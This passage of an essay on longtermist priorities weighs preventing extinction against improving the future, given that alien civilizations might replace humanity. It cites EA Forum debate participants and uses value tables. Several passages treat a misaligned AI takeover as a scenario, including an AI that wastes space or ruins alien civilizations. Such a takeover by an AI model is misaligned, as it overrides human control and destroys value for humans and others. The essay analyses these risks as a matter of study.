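Ord replied that he hadn't addressed aliens explicitly because he thought it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect, and because he didn't know how best to model several civilizations interacting. But he agreed that aliens were quite plausible and that some of the simpler possibilities were worth analyzing.

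Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, represents humanity's value over time as a curve. The area under the curve is the value of our future, and the area between two curves is the value of moving from one to the other. We can easily include replacement by measuring the loss from extinction against our replacements' curve instead of against zero.

Ord's first reason matters more than it may seem. In the earlier example of two possible universes, a 60% chance that we are alone lowered the displaced share to 3%. Extinction would then lose at least 97% as much value as a worthless takeover, provided other civilizations are no better than we are. But the 3% figure applies only to people who count only what they cause and don't take our existence as evidence that civilizations are common. For other people, the displaced share could still be 92%.

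### What counts as our extinction

The EA Forum asked participants in its *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025) whether, at the margin, it is better to reduce the chance that Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct or to make the future better if it survives. A takeover by a thriving AI civilization isn't extinction in this sense, even if it kills every human, so preventing the takeover counts as making the future better. Riché noted in one discussion that someone could then prevent extinction by creating a misaligned AI with bad values.

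MacAskill had complained that people easily confuse existential risk with extinction risk. Humanity could face a 20% existential risk and still have a better than 80% chance of surviving. In the symposium Tremlett organized for the debate week, MacAskill proposed separating four aims: ensuring that Earth has any intelligent future at all, making human-controlled futures better, making AI-controlled futures better, and making human control more likely. The next table, which uses Christiano's guess of 0.25 for an AI-controlled future, shows why this helps.

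| Change | Gain if space would stay empty | Gain if others would take 64% and do as well |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive and keep control, instead of dying out | 1 | 0.36 |
| An AI takes control, instead of everyone dying out | 0.25 | −0.39 |
| Humans keep control, instead of an AI | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| An AI in control does 0.35 units of good instead of 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Humans in control do 10% more good | 0.10 | 0.10 |

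The first two changes both ensure that Earth has an intelligent future, but if others would take our place, one is good and the other is bad. The gains in the last three rows don't depend on replacement. So someone who has no idea whether aliens exist can be more confident about the value of preventing an AI takeover than about that of preventing extinction.

One participant, finm, thought total extinction this century was much less than 1% likely, mainly because an AI that destroyed us would probably survive. MacAskill put the chance at perhaps 1–5%, including disasters after which no technological species would ever evolve on Earth again. If aliens would take 64% of our space and use it as well as we would, eliminating even a 5% risk would gain only 1.8% of our future's value. MacAskill's estimate already allows for successors on Earth, so we shouldn't discount it for them again.

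Andreas Mogensen suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the most important case. It could kill every human while sparing most other life, and Mogensen doubted that evolution would produce another species with a technological culture like ours. MacAskill put the chance that one would appear above 50% but no higher than 90%. If Mogensen is right, such a pandemic is nearly as bad in the long run as a disaster that kills all complex life.

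MacAskill said replacement had long been one of his reasons for favoring work on better futures over preventing total extinction, but he thought it could lower the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of about ten. Riché agreed that this limit holds unless another civilization would soon appear on Earth or life is common around small red stars. A factor of ten is large when choosing between two similar projects, but many of the participants' other disagreements were larger.

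### How much better the future could be

One such disagreement is about how good we should expect the future to be. MacAskill's *Better Futures* series gives an example in which we have an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future if we survive is worth 10% of the best feasible future. The expected loss from not surviving is then 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible future's value. The expected loss from surviving but falling short of the best is 80% of 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

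Replacement can widen this gap. Suppose the 10% doesn't yet subtract what others would have done without us, and they would restore 64% of it after our extinction. If the whole 20% risk is a risk of extinction, the loss from failing to survive is only 0.0072, and the loss from falling short is 100 times as large. But Forethought's model also counts an AI takeover that destroys nearly all value as a failure to survive. If half of the 20% is the risk of such a takeover, the ratio is about 53, and if all of it is, the ratio stays at 36.

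In the symposium, Tyler John guessed that a spacefaring civilization from Earth would by default achieve only 0.0001% of all possible value, because he thinks most of that value lies in a few very efficient ways of using resources, which our descendants probably won't choose. On that guess, a one-percentage-point increase in our chance of making the best use of 1% of the universe would be worth a hundred times as much as avoiding extinction. Ratios like this compare the sizes of two problems, not what a dollar would achieve on each.

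John also offered a toy model with a 90% chance of doom, in which the best future is 1,000 times as good as the default one. He said that preventing extinction would multiply the world's expected value by 10 and securing the best future would multiply it by 100, so preventing extinction would be the better project only if it were 10 times as tractable. But securing the best future if we survive would multiply the expected value by 1,000, so preventing extinction would have to be about 110 times as tractable to be the better project. If replacements would restore 64% of the default future's value, it would have to be about 310 times as tractable.

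Greg Colbourn asked why preventing extinction now would mean losing the better future forever. John had built that loss into the model by assuming that our descendants would use space poorly. If they would instead improve things themselves, a larger share of what we could gain would come from preventing extinction.

MacAskill gave a reason to doubt such large numbers. He imagined a peaceful, happy civilization with complete scientific knowledge that never leaves the solar system and ends when the Sun does. If value is proportional to resources, this civilization achieves less than one part in 10²² of the value we could, because there are about 10²² stars within our reach. That seems wrong to most people, MacAskill included. But views on which value levels off have their own problems, and he didn't have one he was happy with. If value does level off at about the standard of that civilization,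 ordinary survival might get us most of the value of the best future, and there would be much less to gain by making the future better.

### Whether replacement favors taking risks

Bostrom proposed a simple rule that people who want to do the most good should maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Tabarrok argues that replacement undermines this rule. Tabarrok reasons that if nobody else would use the space, extinction would destroy so much more value than flourishing could add that we should often give up some expected value for safety. But if aliens would take our place, we should simply maximize expected value, and technologies that could either destroy us or bring about a utopia, such as AI and biotechnology, look much better.

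Bostrom's argument is still based on expected value, which is higher for safety when the whole future depends on us. Replacement changes how large a gamble's payoff must be to justify the risk. Suppose a risky strategy adds a chance *r* of disaster but makes the future better if all goes well. The table shows how much better the future must be for the gamble to break even in the long run.

| Added risk (*r*) | Extinction, nobody replaces us | Extinction, replacements restore 64% | Worthless AI takeover |
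|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 11% | 4% | 11% |
| 50% | 100% | 36% | 100% |

Tabarrok is therefore right about gambles where losing would leave the galaxies for others to settle. A risky use of biotechnology might be one. But AI belongs in the last column if a misaligned system would settle space, because it would prevent others from taking our place and making up for some of the loss.

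A commenter on Tabarrok's post made a stronger objection, that a misaligned AI would endanger every alien civilization within its reach. In Finnveden's central estimate, our descendants would get 5% of the reachable universe, and extinction would leave 1.8% of it empty. An AI that created nothing of value would waste the whole 5%. If it also ruined a tenth of what others had built in the remaining 95%, the loss would rise to 14.5%, about eight times the loss from extinction.

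That outcome isn't very likely if civilizations can defend what they hold, as Finnveden assumes. Many of the neighbors would have started long before our AI and would have powerful AI of their own. Our descendants might start wars too, so we should count only the harm the AI would do beyond what they would have done. But the neighbors hold so much that even a small chance of widespread destruction is a reason for more caution about AI than the table suggests.

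Short-run effects also count against gambling. A 10% risk of killing everyone means an expected 800 million deaths among people alive today, and aliens would not make up for them. However, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* emphasizes that slowing AI would deny existing people its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay would still lead to fewer deaths than the 80 million expected from a one-percentage-point risk of killing everyone. So even someone who cared only about people alive now, and was that hopeful about AI, should accept a year's delay to avoid such a risk.

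Tabarrok also expects economic growth and limiting climate change to become more important relative to preventing extinction, and they would, but not by much. By Bostrom's reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years if nobody would replace us. If replacement leaves 36% of the value of our survival, that falls to 3.6 million years, which is still far longer than any delay that faster growth could prevent.

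Bostrom's rule has a weakness here because it treats all existential disasters alike. Suppose we can cut the risk of extinction from a pandemic by two percentage points, or the risk of an AI takeover that creates nothing of value by one. Under the rule, we should work on the pandemic, since that adds more to the chance of an acceptable outcome. But if replacements would restore 64% of our future's value after the pandemic, reducing the pandemic risk is worth 0.72% of that value, and reducing the takeover risk is worth 1%.

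It also treats all acceptable outcomes alike. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that events in the near future could determine much of civilization's course for a very long time, so we may be able to make a lasting difference without preventing a disaster. Its suggestions include requiring governments to reauthorize major treaties periodically, especially those on space resources and the rights of digital beings.

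### Choosing between two projects

Two projects that cost the same can illustrate when replacement should change our priorities. One raises the chance that our descendants settle space from 80% to 81%. The other makes what they do there slightly better. The table shows how large *q* times *a/v* must be before we should prefer the second project.

| Improvement from the second project | *q* × *a/v* at which the ranking flips | *a/v* needed if *q* is 0.64 |
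|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 0.5% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 0.25% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.1% | 0.92 | 1.44 |

If the second project would make the future 1.25% better, the two projects are equally good when nobody would replace us, and any replacement favors the second. If *q* is 0.64 and the second project would make the future only 0.25% better, we should prefer survival unless others would do at least 1.25 times as much good per galaxy as we would. With the same *q* and an improvement of 0.5%, we should prefer the second project if others would do as much good per galaxy as we would, but not if they would do only 40% as much.

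With a displaced share of 3% and equally good replacements, the second project needs an improvement of 1.2% to rank higher. With Riché's figure of 0.75, it needs 0.31%. Switching between the two estimates therefore changes the ranking only when the projects' tractability differs by less than about a factor of four.

Mogensen doubted that improvements would last, because later generations can undo a change in values or institutions, whereas extinction is permanent. If a project would make the future 0.5% better but has a one-in-five chance of lasting, its expected improvement is 0.1%, and the ranking flips at 0.92 instead of 0.60. MacAskill answered that some group or set of institutions is quite a bit more likely to lock in its values this century than we are to go extinct. Rulers could use advanced AI to enforce their institutions indefinitely, or whoever first held a star system might be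 able to defend it forever. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in.

Survival may not last either. If surviving this century left us with only an even chance of surviving all later dangers, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would raise our chance of settling space by half a point. The first project would then have to cut this century's risk by twice as much to match its figure in the table. Mogensen noted that the case for preventing extinction therefore depends on the danger being temporary.

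MacAskill also expects much more spending on survival than on improving the long-term future. US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 0.1% chance that everyone in the country dies should be worth over $1 trillion to Americans. Others in the symposium objected that officials designed this figure for much smaller decisions. The figure is better evidence that people could come to care about extinction than that they will pay to prevent it. But almost nobody would pay to improve how distant galaxies are used, so the best opportunities to do that may still be open.

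During the debate week, David Manheim asked in a post whether increasing the value of the future is tractable. MacAskill had given some reason for optimism in the symposium two days earlier. He said that work on AI takeover had seemed intractable a decade before, and that he had been very skeptical of it, but research and new organizations had since made it practical. *How to make the future better*, an essay in the *Better Futures* series, suggests things to do but says that some may not be tractable and some might conflict with reducing existential risk. The series proposes preventing autocracy after advanced AI arrives, slowing the rapid improvement of AI, and agreeing on rules for space and for the rights of AI systems. Nobody has measured how much any of these would improve the distant future, so for now we can only guess which row of the table they belong in.
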